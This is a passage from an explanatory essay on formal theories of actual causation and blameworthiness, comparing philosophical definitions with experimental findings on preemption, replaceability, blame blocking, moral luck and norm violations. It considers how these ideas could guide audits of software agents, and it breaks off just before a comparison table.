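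Beckers mainly criticises Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who published seven definitions of actual cause between 2020 and 2025. In most of their papers, they criticised other definitions for failing to separate early preemption from the switch. Early on, they held that the structure of the equations was enough to separate the two, although one of their 2021 definitions counts both acts as causes. In 2022 they extended the structural approach to two alternative models of the switch and criticised Halpern for resorting to normality. By 2024 their own definitions needed a similar condition to give the verdict they wanted on those models.

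Under that condition, an analyst may set aside an independent fact, such as the supervisor's readiness, only if it is "deviant", for example because it breaks a moral norm. Readiness to commit murder breaks a moral norm, so the analyst can set it aside, and the trainee's shot counts as a cause. Beckers then describes a case with the same equations, in which the victim reaches hospital alive and a trainee surgeon successfully removes the bullet while a supervising surgeon stands ready to take over. A supervising surgeon *ought* to be ready, so the analyst may not set that fact aside. The three most recent definitions therefore imply that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient to survive.

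Beckers thinks it plausible that people would call both trainees causes. He offers no survey of the surgeon case, but his criticism doesn't depend on one. Andreas and Günther defended each definition by its fit with supposedly shared intuitions, then changed their account of what those intuitions respond to. Beckers concludes that intuitions cannot serve as fixed data when their own proponents revise them in this way. He also proves that their newest definition, which they present as an alternative to counterfactual accounts, agrees in every model with a definition stated in counterfactual terms. Choosing between those philosophical schools would therefore make no difference to an audit.

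Clark Glymour and colleagues had objected more broadly in 2010 that philosophers fit their definitions to intuitions about a handful of cases. An outcome with two yes-or-no causes can depend on them in 16 ways, one with three causes in 256, and one with four in 65,536. A definition can therefore give the accepted answer in a dozen stories about assassins and rock throwers and still give the wrong answer in most of the situations a team of software agents could get into.

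One way around the objection is to start from the purpose of causal claims instead of from examples. Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, takes that purpose to be learning and communicating a model of how things work. On his account, someone who is unsure about the details of a model should also take certain simpler versions of it seriously. For Suzy and Billy, the simplification removes the link between Billy's rock and the bottle, so the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without her throw the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. This approach reaches the usual verdict, which is mildly reassuring, but it cannot establish what people outside philosophy would say.

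### What people say when they see who got there first

Most writers assume that people agree about Suzy. In *Causation*, a review of experiments on the concept, Rose and Danks report "wide agreement" that she was the cause but give no figures. In *Time and Singular Causation*, Stephan, Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2020) call the verdict intuitive and use it to check their model.

Clare Walsh and Steven Sloman put a slightly modified version of the rock story to participants in 2011, along with many other stories. According to Rose and Danks's summary, people rated a factor as more of a cause when they knew that a continuous physical process connected it to the outcome. That favours Suzy as the cause, since her rock touched the bottle. But many participants also cared whether the outcome depended on the factor, and in many of the stories 30 to 40 per cent of people gave the minority answer. Rose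 and Danks do not single out the rock story, so this range is a reason for caution about philosophers' examples in general and does not measure disagreement about Suzy.

Gerstenberg and colleagues tested preemption with billiard balls. In one of 32 video clips, ball A knocks another ball through a gate, and ball B arrives just too late to do the same. The 41 participants rated how responsible A and B each were, on separate sliders from "not at all" to "very much". Almost all of them rated A close to the maximum and B at zero. They disagreed more about overdetermination, where two balls struck the target together and either would have been enough. Most people then gave each ball a rating of 50 or 100.

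To explain such ratings, the researchers separate *whether* an outcome occurred from *how* it occurred. Their counterfactual simulation model assumes that people run noisy mental simulations of what would have happened otherwise. It includes three tests:

- **Whether:** would the outcome have failed to occur if this ball had been absent?
- **How:** would the exact time or place of the outcome have been different if this ball had started from a slightly different position?
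- **Sufficiency:** would this ball have made the difference if the other ball had been absent?

Ball A mostly fails the first test, since B would probably have produced the outcome anyway, but it passes the other two. Ball B is ruled out before these tests, because removing it would not have changed even the details of the outcome. Across all the clips, the "whether" test alone correlated with average ratings at .61. Adding "how" raised the correlation to .82, and adding sufficiency as well raised it to .87. The but-for test is a "whether" test, so it misses much of what people respond to here.

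The model still rates A too low. Its fitted weights imply a rating of about 75: a baseline of 11, plus 7 for the small chance that B would have failed, 25 for "how" and 32 for sufficiency. A structural model that includes the hits fits the near-unanimous pattern better with Chockler and Halpern's measure, which gives 1 to the ball that arrived first and 0 to the other. Alechina and colleagues' value of 1/2 is further off. This agreement is about cause, though, not blame. Participants weren't blaming the balls, and when the researchers asked a new group whether each ball had caused the outcome, the answers closely matched the responsibility ratings.

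Another of their experiments includes a case close to the railway switch. In one clip, ball A collides with ball B, and B goes through the gate. Without the collision, B would have entered a working "teleport" that would have sent it through the same gate. As with the train, the collision only selects the route. The 82 participants judged both what role A had played and what would have happened without it. Those who considered the alternative first gave A a very low causal rating, while those who judged A's role first rated it somewhat higher. Lay people therefore tend to agree with philosophers about switches, but their answers depend on the order of the questions.

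### When nobody saw which came first

In the billiard clips, participants could see which ball won. Investigators often have to infer this, and Stephan and colleagues studied how people do it. In their story, two watchtowers each send a pigeon to a palace when they spot invaders, and the first pigeon to arrive sets off the alarm. Participants learned how quickly each tower reacted and how long its pigeons flew. They were then told that on one occasion both towers had sent a pigeon and the alarm had gone off, and they rated how strongly they believed that one particular tower had set it off.

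The first experiment had 384 participants. In all four versions, one pigeon would have arrived 0.8 seconds before the other. The ratings below run from 0 (definitely not the cause) to 1 (definitely the cause).

| Why one pigeon arrived first | Tower whose pigeon arrived first | Other tower |
|---|---|---|
| Its tower reacted sooner | .75 | .21 |
| It flew faster | .83 | .25 |
| It left later but flew much faster | .66 | .47 |
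| It left much sooner but flew more slowly | .69 | .42 |

People combined the two kinds of information and favoured the tower whose pigeon would have arrived first. But the other tower's ratings always stayed well above the zero that ball B received. The two towers' ratings moved closer together as the arrival times became harder to work out. Because the question was about strength of belief, a rating of .42 is best read as doubt about what happened, not as a judgement that the tower was 42 per cent of the cause.

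Stephan and colleagues' model treats the answer as a probability:

probability that the target caused the outcome = s × (1 − a × p) / (s + a − s × a)

Here s is the target's strength, the chance that it would produce the outcome alone, and a is the strength of its competitor. The last term, p, is the chance that the competitor acts first when both are strong enough. If Suzy and Billy never miss, s and a are both 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − p. Suzy's rock certainly arrives first, so she gets 1 and Billy gets 0. A formula that ignores timing would give both 1.

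In a second experiment, with 200 participants, flight times varied and overlapped. As the target tower went from almost always faster to almost always slower, its average rating fell from .91 to .11, and it was .54 when the two towers were equally fast. The model's predictions correlated at .99 with the average ratings and at .83 with individual ratings.

Reliability matters too, because a faster pigeon that gets lost can't preempt a slower one. In the fourth experiment, with another 384 participants, people gave the slower tower .23 when 93 per cent of each tower's pigeons got through, and .39 when only 40 per cent did. The formula gives about .07 and .38. People's answers shifted in the direction the formula predicts, but when both towers were reliable, people suspected the slower one more than the formula warrants.

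An auditor can use this without giving up structural models. If both causes are completely reliable, the five-variable model in which the target arrives first is the correct one with probability 1 − p. The auditor can therefore write a model for each order of arrival, apply the definition to both, and weight each verdict by the probability of that order.

### If someone else would have stepped in

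Billy had already thrown his rock, but often the backup is only a person who would have done the job if asked. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) investigated whether such people reduce the responsibility of the one who acted. In its story, building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. Participants saw which three had helped and how many others of each trade lived in the village, then rated each helper's responsibility for the finished ship from 0 to 100. Half the participants judged gears in a machine instead.

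Wu and Gerstenberg define replaceability as the probability that at least one replacement would have been available:

replaceability = 1 − (the product, over all replacements, of each one's chance of being unavailable)

In the first of three experiments, each with 100 participants, responsibility ratings fell as the number of replacements rose, and the first replacement made the most difference. The fitted model gives a craftsperson with no replacement a rating of 88 and subtracts up to 28 points as replacement becomes certain. In the second experiment, ratings also depended on how available the replacements were. A helper with four busy replacements averaged about 70, and one with four readily available replacements about 63. The effect appeared again in the third experiment. It also held for gears, which suggests it has little to do with moral judgement.

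In the first experiment, the replacement model best fit 32 of the 50 people who judged craftspeople. The other 18 better fit a simpler model, in which everyone who contributes is equally responsible, no matter how many others could have replaced them.

Wu and Gerstenberg point out that Chockler and Halpern's score also falls as replacements are added, and by less each time. With three replacements it would be 1/4, because all three would have to be unavailable before the ship depended on the helper. The score falls much more steeply than people's ratings, and it also depends on which variables the model includes. If the model records whether each replacement actually *joined in*, the analyst can hold fixed the fact that none did. The ship then depends on the helper without any change to the facts, so the helper scores 1 however many replacements there were. Alechina and colleagues' count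 would still give 1/4 for three replacements, and people's ratings are between the two.

These ratings are hard to reconcile with the billiard clip, where participants held ball A almost fully responsible although B would probably have replaced it. The displays may explain some of the difference. Participants watching the balls could contrast the one that hit the target with one that never touched it. In the ship task, all three helpers contributed equally and differed mainly in the number and availability of their replacements.

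The ships were always built, so the experiments did not measure blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect replaceability to reduce blame for harm in the same way. They cite an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in which more people agreed to let a mouse be killed for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. That result concerns what people are willing to do when someone else might do it anyway, not whether onlookers accept that as an excuse.

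### Which verdicts are safe to encode

When the record shows which act took effect, an audit tool can safely treat that act as a cause and the act it preempted as not a cause. The direct evidence comes from a small sample of people who watched billiard balls, but their answers were close to unanimous, and the definition gives the same answers. The tool must also require every model to include, for each suspected act, a variable for whether that act took effect. Otherwise, a suspected party could turn a clear case of preemption into a tie by submitting the three-variable model. If the record doesn't show which act took effect, the tool should report a probability.

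Even a complete record may not help in some digital cases. Suppose two agents send identical deletion commands, and the system obeys whichever arrives first. Removing either command might not change when or how the file disappeared. Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot handle this kind of case, which philosophers call trumping, because neither command would make a difference in the model. A structural model can handle it, but only if the modeller adds a variable for which command the system executed.

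Switches are less suitable for automation. Using one variable for routes that exclude each other gives the answer most people lean towards, but someone has to recognise that the routes exclude each other, and people's answers depend on what they considered first. A tool should flag these cases for a person to decide. It should also leave out any rule that makes causation depend on whether the backup was morally proper, because the surgeon and the assassin would then get opposite verdicts for the same structure. A discount for replaceability has some support as a modest adjustment to responsibility for good outcomes. If it were applied to harms without further evidence, every agent in a large fleet of identical copies would have an excuse.

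Constraining an agent raises a different problem, because the agent has to choose before anyone knows whose act will take effect. If it is confident that another agent's act will take effect first, it can expect to cause almost nothing, so a penalty on expected causation alone would hardly discourage it from attempting the harm. People may well blame someone for such an attempt, even if another person's act takes effect first.

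## A failed poisoning, where blame does not follow causation

Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had missed, but most people would punish even some attempts that could never have succeeded. Cushman tested one such attempt in the last experiment of *Crime and punishment*. Brown and Smith are runners, and Smith is the favourite for a championship race. Brown is certain that Smith has a fatal allergy to poppy seeds, so when Smith leaves the table at a banquet, Brown sprinkles some on his salad. Smith has no such allergy. In one version, he finishes the salad and is fine. In the other, he dies because he is allergic to hazelnuts, which were already in the salad.

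Each participant read one version, imagined being on the jury, and chose one of nine prison sentences for Brown, ranging from none to life. The table gives the percentage who chose none.

| Sample | Smith is unharmed | Smith dies from the hazelnuts |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people per version) | 19.5% | 34.5% |
| Second (100 people per version) | 16% | 45% |

The death, which Brown did nothing to cause, roughly doubled his chance of going free. It made no significant difference to the sentences given by people who punished him. In the first sample, the difference in sentences was also not significant when everyone was included. Cushman noticed the difference in "none" answers only when inspecting the data, and collected the second sample to confirm it.

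These jurors judged punishment, but an earlier experiment in the same paper also asked about blame, using stories like the one about Jenny's welding. This time, if Jenny did not burn her partner, the partner picked up another piece of hot metal and was burned anyway. Participants then blamed her markedly less than when nobody was hurt. Whether Jenny caused the burn explained 56 per cent of the variation in blame, compared with 22 per cent when the alternative was no burn, and the share explained by her beliefs fell from 50 to 25 per cent. The shares for wrongness hardly changed. This comparison was between separate groups using an abstract scale, which is one reason Cushman went on to test the story of the runners, with prison terms as the measure.

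### What the formal scores give the runner

If we treat Smith's allergies as background facts, removing the poppy seeds changes nothing in either version. Brown therefore caused nothing, and his degree of responsibility is 0 both times. (If the poppy-seed allergy has its own variable, the original Halpern-Pearl definition does make him a cause of the death, by supposing that Smith had the allergy and that there were no hazelnuts. The same freedom made loading an unfired gun a cause, and the modified definition again avoids it.)

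Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame depends on what Brown believed. He was certain that the seeds would kill Smith and that nothing else would, so his degree of blame is 1 in both versions.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, developed a fuller score, the degree of blameworthiness. It compares the act with each alternative the agent had:

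rise = chance of the outcome given the act − chance of the outcome given the alternative (or 0 if this is negative)

degree of blameworthiness relative to the alternative = rise × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The formula uses the chances as they stood before the act. The extra cost is the additional effort, danger or distress the alternative would have caused the agent, or 0 if there would have been none. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The agent's overall score is the highest score across all the alternatives.

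In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if the agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five still die, and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a score of 0 for the five deaths and, if pulling the lever has no cost, 0.8 for the sixth. If pulling it would injure the agent, at a cost of 30, the score for the sixth death drops to 0.56 with N at 100, but only to about 0.78 with N at 1,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the discount is "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) shows how a program could learn the probabilities and utilities from records of past decisions, but someone still has to choose N.

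Brown believed that the seeds would raise the chance of Smith's death from 0 to 1, and leaving the salad alone would have taken no effort, so he scores 1 for Smith's death. A modeller could lower this score by counting his worse chance of winning the race as a drawback of leaving the salad alone. Brown also scores 1 in the version where Smith lives, because the score is fixed before anyone eats the salad.

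Intention has a separate definition. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other act would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been going to happen anyway. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who is having lunch with Sibella. Louis would not plant the bomb if Rufus were going to die anyway, so he intends Rufus's death. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so he does not intend hers. If he wants both dead, either death alone would be reason enough for the bomb, so the definition has to treat both deaths as settled at once.

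The choice of variables also affects what counts as intended. Suppose an agent diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one person, and the collision stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent counts as intending the collision but not the death. If it has one variable for both, the agent counts as intending the death.

Brown intended Smith's death in both versions, because he would have had no reason to touch the salad if Smith had been going to die anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as ingredients of moral responsibility and leave open how to combine them. But Brown scores the same on all three in both versions, so no combination of them will reproduce the jurors' leniency.

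The two versions do differ if the analyst mixes two points of view, combining Brown's belief that the seeds are deadly with the hazelnuts, which he knew nothing about. Smith then dies whatever Brown does, so the rise and the score are both 0, while the score in the other version stays at 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result in a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons a man, but if he had not, a third party would have persuaded him to shoot the man instead. If the third party was certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is 0, although he caused the death and intended it. They consider this reasonable because nobody can really be certain of such a thing. But the score still falls as the backup becomes more reliable, so an audit relying on it alone would understate the blame of a poisoner with a dependable accomplice.

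### Why a coincidence might make jurors lenient

Cushman proposes that people judge by two competing processes. One starts from a harm and looks for whoever caused it, while the other starts from an act and examines what the agent believed and wanted. When Smith dies, the search for a cause leads to the hazelnuts, and some people then let Brown go without weighing what he meant to do. When Smith survives, there is no harm to trace, so people judge only Brown's state of mind. Cushman calls the effect "blame blocking". The theory explains why some jurors dropped the punishment entirely while the rest punished as before. A simpler theory, in which people check for a cause first and a guilty mind second, fails because it implies that people would let Brown go free when nobody is hurt.

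The two groups may also have understood the question differently. When someone has died, people may take "How much prison time does Brown deserve?" to be about the death, for which he deserves none. Prochownik and Cushman (2019), in *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions?*, tested this by giving 1,280 Americans one of sixteen stories each. Half were asked about the agent's complete set of behaviours, and the effect was no smaller with this wording.

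They then repeated the runner experiment and analysed 840 answers. Of the people who read that Smith died, 35 per cent chose no punishment, against 18 per cent of those who read that he was unharmed. This is very close to Cushman's first result. Prochownik and Cushman also asked everyone in the first group what they had thought the question was about. The table shows their answers; the figure for "the death only" is an estimate calculated from the other percentages.

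| What they thought the punishment was for | People | Chose no punishment |
|---|---|---|
| The poppy seeds only | 237 | 22% |
| Both the seeds and the death | 102 | 43% |
| The death only | 81 | about 64% |

When the people who thought only of the death are excluded, the difference shrinks but remains, at 28 per cent against 18. Prochownik and Cushman conclude that misreading cannot explain the whole effect. That seems right, but misreading may explain a good part of it, because among those who had only the poppy seeds in mind the difference was four points and not statistically significant. This breakdown is also open to doubt, because people said how they had read the question after choosing a sentence, and some may have picked the reading that justified their leniency.

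Bertram Malle and colleagues had suggested that people average a heavy penalty for the attempt with a light one for the death. The 102 people who had both in mind also gave a separate sentence for each. Their sentence for the two together was no lower than their sentence for the attempt alone, so they were not averaging. 40 per cent of them gave no punishment even for the attempt alone.

Prochownik and Cushman left two explanations untested. The extra detail in the version with the death may distract people from Brown. Or people may feel that his act made no difference because Smith would have died anyway, which is the mixed point of view that brought the formal score down to 0. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) makes a similar question central to its model of moral judgement, in which observers imagine the agent's intention away and ask whether the suffering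 would still have happened. *Counterfactual and Semi-factual Thoughts in Moral Judgements about Failed Attempts to Harm* (2017) suggests another explanation. It found that people blame and punish a failed attempt more when they imagine how things could have turned out worse, provided they think the agent had no reason for the attempt. A worse ending is much easier to imagine if Smith is alive than if he is already dead.

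### Repeating the experiment in Poland and Germany

Prochownik and Unterhuber (2018), in *Does the Blame Blocking Effect for Assignments of Punishment Generalize*, found the effect among 262 Polish people without legal education, but whether the victim died explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in sentences. The effect appeared only when the question stated explicitly that it covered everything the agent had done, which should have removed the effect if misreading were the cause. Among law students, one experiment found the effect in first-years but not in more advanced students, and another with 318 students did not find it. Prochownik and Unterhuber had expected legal training to weaken the effect, because Western criminal law generally judges an attempt without regard to events the agent neither intended nor influenced.

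A larger study in Germany mostly failed to find the effect. Prochownik, Wiegmann and Horvath (2021), in *Blame Blocking and Expertise Effects Revisited*, gave two stories of attempted murder to 1,260 people, including students of law, philosophy and natural science and people who had never been to university. The average sentence was 8.0 years when the victim died by coincidence and 7.9 years when the victim was unharmed. The clearest sign of the effect came from the non-university group. In a story set on a building site, 18.9 per cent of them chose no punishment when the victim died, compared with 6.9 per cent when the victim survived. The same group showed no significant difference in the allergy story.

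The German study differed from the earlier ones in ways that might matter. Participants typed in a number of years instead of picking from a list, which may have made them think harder. The researchers also evened out the amount of detail, so that on the building site a falling beam either killed the victim or narrowly missed. If the effect were due to distraction, this change should have removed it, but the building site was the scenario where the effect remained. Prochownik and colleagues mention that the effect may depend on culture or language.

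In all these places, most people punish the attacker in both versions. Even after the coincidental death, between 55 and 66 per cent of the American jurors sent Brown to prison, and about 80 per cent of the German non-university group punished the attacker in each story. An audit that found fault only when an agent had caused harm would clear Brown both times, contrary to the majority's judgement. If the audit instead judged him by his beliefs, it would find him at fault both times, and its verdicts would differ mainly from those of the minority who let him off.

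### When a bad outcome makes people harsher

In the runner's story, a death made some people more lenient. Usually a bad outcome makes people judge an agent more harshly, even when the agent's knowledge and intentions are the same. Philosophers call this moral luck. Cushman gives the example of two friends in Massachusetts who drive home drunk and lose control on the ice. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other hits a child and faces at least two and a half years in prison. If both ran the same risk of killing someone, they have the same degree of blameworthiness for a death.

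*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) revisits a much-used story about a man called Garmess, who comes home early, hears noises upstairs, and kills an unseen person in his daughter's bedroom. In different versions, the victim is a burglar or an innocent friend of the family. In the original 1989 experiment by Mark Alicke and Teresa Davis, people rated Garmess's blame at an average of 3.61 out of 10 for killing the burglar and 5.78 for killing the friend.

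Nobes and colleagues suspected that negligence confounded such results. Most stories do not say how careful the agent was, so readers may infer carelessness from the harm. For instance, when Jenny accidentally burns her partner, readers may think she should have asked the teacher about the risk or told the partner to wear gloves.

In the first experiment, 300 people judged versions of the story in which Garmess used either a gun or a baseball bat. They rated him as more negligent when the victim was innocent, though nothing he knew or did had changed. The victim's identity accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in punishment not explained by other factors, but only 4 per cent for blame. A second experiment, with 241 people, used sharper contrasts, varying whether Garmess was armed and whether the supposed intruder was harmed. The outcome now had a strong direct effect on punishment,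 but it still affected blame and wrongness mainly through perceived negligence.

*They should have known better* (2022) found the same division in judgements of a driver who steers through a pile of leaves. Nobes and colleagues report that 3 per cent of people in that study wanted to jail her if the pile hid sticks, and 80 per cent if it hid two children.

This makes a belief-based score more promising as a model of blame. Such a score cannot reproduce the direct effect that consequences seemed to have on blame in Cushman's data. But if much of that effect was a judgement about carelessness, the score could reproduce it by using the risk that the agent should have recognised. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow for this, as Chockler and Halpern did for the doctor who had not read about a drug's side effects.

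Statistics of this kind cannot prove which judgement came first, though. Alicke holds that people react to the harm, decide to blame, and then call the agent negligent to justify it. The ratings of Garmess would look much the same if Alicke were right.

### Whether a formal model should leave outcomes out

A defender of the belief-based score can reply that sensitivity to outcomes is a mistake, and that a model is better without it. Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments* reports a 2014 study by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues in which most people said that luck should not affect moral judgement, although it affected their own. Kupfer and colleagues cite evidence that people under mental strain judge accidents more harshly but do not change their view of failed attempts, which suggests that excusing bad luck takes effort.

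More direct evidence comes from *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2023), which reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. A harmful outcome led people to judge that the harm had been more probable all along, and so to see more negligence and more fault. Kneer and Skoczeń call this a systematic cognitive distortion. The formula for the formal score does not include the actual outcome, but if an auditor decides only after an accident what risk the agent should have recognised, hindsight will inflate that risk estimate and therefore the score.

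Sometimes, however, an auditor is right to learn from an outcome. Suppose half of all agents are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident, and the other half are careless and have a 5 per cent chance. An auditor who knows nothing else about an agent should put the risk it ran at 3 per cent. After an accident, the probability that the agent was careless rises from 1/2 to 5/6, and the estimated risk rises to about 4.3 per cent. The degree of blameworthiness should rise too, because the auditor has learned something about the agent's conduct. If a full record already shows what precautions the agent took, the auditor learns nothing more about its conduct from the accident, and raising the degree of blameworthiness further would be hindsight bias.

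The reply is weakest for punishment, where outcomes matter even after researchers allow for perceived negligence. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes an experiment in which people punished someone more for rolling a die when it landed badly, although no amount of care can improve a roll. The law makes a similar distinction between the two drunk drivers. A score that ignores outcomes does not describe how courts or the public punish, although one can argue that both are wrong.

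Adding a penalty whenever harm occurs would be a poor repair, because it would raise Brown's score for a death he did not cause. Guglielmo points out that Cushman's model combines the occurrence of harm and the agent's causing it into one input, whereas blame depends more on the causing. A better candidate is therefore a weighted sum of the degree of blameworthiness and the degree of responsibility for the harm. In Cushman's first two experiments, the effects of belief, desire and consequence were close to additive, which supports a sum rather than a product. A product would give Brown a score of zero in both versions. The sum gives him the same positive score in both, so it misses blame blocking, but given the German results, that is a minor flaw.

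## Two employees log in and the computer crashes, where one broke a rule

The philosopher Joshua Knobe devised a case in which two people contribute equally to a mishap but only one does wrong. Lauren and Jane work for a company whose computer system crashes if two or more people log in at the same time. Company policy allows Lauren to log in but forbids Jane to. Both log in at once, and the system crashes.

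The system crashes if Lauren and Jane both log in, so the equation has the same form as the one for the wet forest. Every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition again counts both acts as causes, and each act has a degree of responsibility of 1. The model does not include the company's policy.

In *Following the FAD*, Livengood, Sytsma and Rose asked 72 people how far they agreed that each woman had caused the crash, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. They then gave other groups versions without the policy, including one in which the system crashes if even one person logs in, and only Lauren does.

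| Version | Lauren | Jane |
|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids Jane to log in | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| No policy | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| No policy, and the system is designed for one user | 3.18 | 3.23 |
| Lauren alone, no policy | 2.70 | – |
| Lauren alone, and the policy forbids her to log in | 5.56 | – |

Removing the policy lowered Jane's rating by 2.5 points and barely changed Lauren's. Without the policy, people tended to deny that either woman had caused the crash. They even denied that Lauren had caused it when she was the only person involved and the crash would not have happened without her.

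One possible reason is that people held the machine responsible. When Livengood and colleagues also asked about the computer in the version without a policy, its average rating was 6.44. But a fault in the machine cannot fully explain this, because people still leaned towards denying that either woman was a cause when the system worked as designed.

### Whether a definition has to agree with these answers

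Livengood and colleagues use the term "folk attribution desideratum" for the idea that a theory of actual causation should agree with what untrained people say about particular cases. They argue that Halpern, Pearl and Hitchcock all meant their theories to pass this test. If so, the login studies count against those theories. Some philosophers are more cautious, such as L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, who warn against enshrining intuitions but still treat them as important guides.

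Defenders of the Halpern-Pearl definition can also reply that people were answering a different question. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, distinguish deciding which factors influenced an outcome from picking out the important ones, which they call causal selection. Oxygen influences every forest fire, but people name the lightning. On this view, the definition covers influence, while people who read "Lauren caused the crash" are likely to judge whether she was an important cause.

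This reply has some appeal for an auditor, who needs to know that the crash required Lauren's login even if nobody would say she caused it. But the definition treats the two women alike, so it gives the auditor no ranking, even though people's ratings of them differ by almost three points.

### Adding normality to the definition

In 2015, Halpern and Hitchcock added normality to the definition by ordering possible situations according to how usual, permitted or proper they are. An event counts as a cause only if an analyst can show that the outcome depended on it using a situation at least as normal as what actually happened. An arsonist's act can therefore count as a cause of a warehouse fire, because it is more normal for nobody to set the fire, but the oxygen in the warehouse can't, because a warehouse without oxygen would be much less normal.

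Jane's alternative is to obey the policy, which is more normal than what she did. Lauren's alternative is to stay logged out. The policy permits her to log in but doesn't require it, and we aren't told that she usually does, so staying logged out seems about as normal as logging in. Both women therefore still count as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest grading causes by how normal the best alternative is, which would rank Jane as the stronger cause.

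A modeller could match people's yes-or-no answers by treating logging in as more normal for Lauren than staying out, since she has permission. Livengood and colleagues object that this gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Under this approach, both women would count as causes by default, and Lauren would be ruled out only because she had permission. If there were no policy, both would therefore remain causes, but people say that neither is. The ratings suggest instead that Jane counts as a cause because she broke the rule.

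Livengood and colleagues' own repair ignores how common an act is and treats anything the rules allow as normal. Jane is then the only cause when the policy forbids her to log in, and nobody is a cause when there is no policy. This matches the ratings, but it would be a poor rule for an investigation. If two software agents wiped a database by acting at the same moment, each within its permissions, neither would count as a cause, and the investigator would have no reason to look at how they interacted.

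### A graded measure and a surprising prediction

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, replaced the yes-or-no condition with a score. They suppose that people judge an event by imagining the situation again, sometimes with the event and sometimes without it. When people imagine it without the event, they check whether the event was necessary, with everything else as it actually was. When they imagine it with the event, they check whether the event would be sufficient if other things varied. The score is a weighted average:

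causal strength = (1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Here p is how readily people imagine an event happening, which is higher for events that are more common or more acceptable. Suppose p is .1 for Jane's login and .9 for Lauren's. Both logins were necessary for the crash, so each has a necessity of 1. Jane's login is sufficient only if Lauren also logs in, so its sufficiency is .9, and Lauren's is sufficient only if Jane also logs in, so its sufficiency is .1.

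- Jane: .9 × 1 + .1 × .9 = .99
- Lauren: .1 × 1 + .9 × .1 = .19

Now suppose that either login alone would crash the system. Each login was therefore sufficient but not necessary, so the score is p, which is .1 for Jane and .9 for Lauren. The formula predicts that breaking a rule makes someone *less* of a cause when either act would have been enough.

Icard and colleagues tested this with 426 people and four stories about two characters, Billy and Suzy. In one, their boss tells Suzy to come to the office at 9 am and tells Billy to stay away. Both arrive, and a motion detector goes off. The detector needs two people in one version and only one in the other. A second experiment, with 370 people, replaced the broken rule with an improbable event. The table gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that Billy or the event was a cause.

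| | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Billy breaks no rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Improbable event | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| Probable event | 4.58 | 4.67 |

The reversal appeared for both kinds of norm, although ratings fell less when either act was enough than they rose when both were needed. An auditor can't infer from Billy's lower rating that people blamed him less, because the question was about cause. It would be odd if people blamed him less for disobeying.

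### When one person's wrongdoing makes another less of a cause

The formula also implies that Lauren's score depends on Jane's conduct. Courts have reasoned similarly. In *Carter v. Towne* (1870), a seller supplied gunpowder to a child, whose mother and aunt then hid it where they knew the child could reach it. The child found it and was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause because the relatives had been negligent.

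Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues tested this effect in four experiments in *Causal Superseding*. In one, which is close to Knobe's case, Billy and Suzy log in to a central computer at the same time, and this unexpectedly deletes some emails. When the policy allowed both to log in, Suzy's average causal rating was 4.12. When it forbade Billy to log in, her rating fell to 2.13, although she had done the same thing, and Billy's rose from 3.97 to 5.98.

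The effect disappeared when Suzy's act would have been enough by itself. In the motion detector story, Billy's disobedience lowered Suzy's causal rating from 4.11 to 2.46 when the detector needed two people, but left it at about 4.6 when one was enough. This rules out the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causation, because Suzy's rating would then have fallen in both versions.

These results partly conflict with those of Livengood and colleagues, who found that Jane's violation raised her own rating and hardly affected Lauren's. This may be because Lauren's rating was already low without a policy and had little room to fall. The comparison stories also differed. Kominsky and colleagues stated that both employees had permission, whereas Livengood and colleagues removed the policy altogether. In both sets of studies, people rated the rule-breaker well above the other person when both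 acts were needed. The studies differ in how willing people were to call anyone a cause when nobody broke a rule.

That variation is a problem for the graded measure. If both logins are equally normal, each scores 1 − p + p², which is never below .75. The formula therefore predicts that Lauren's score will rise from .19 to at least .75 when the policy disappears. Suzy's rating rose only to about the middle of the scale when Billy had permission too, and Lauren's stayed near the bottom.

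### Newer models of the same judgments

Quillien and Lucas keep the idea that people imagine alternatives but change both steps. In their model, people imagine situations fairly close to what actually happened. In each one, they leave each factor as it was with probability s and otherwise redraw it according to its normal probability. The causal score is the correlation between the event and the outcome across these imagined situations. Their experiments suggested a value of .73 for s.

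To apply this to Lauren and Jane, we have to assume that breaking a rule works like being improbable. With the same starting figures of .1 for Jane and .9 for Lauren, people would imagine Jane logging in about 76 per cent of the time (.73 + .27 × .1) and Lauren about 97 per cent. The next table compares the scores this gives with those from the earlier formula. In the middle row, both logins start at .9.

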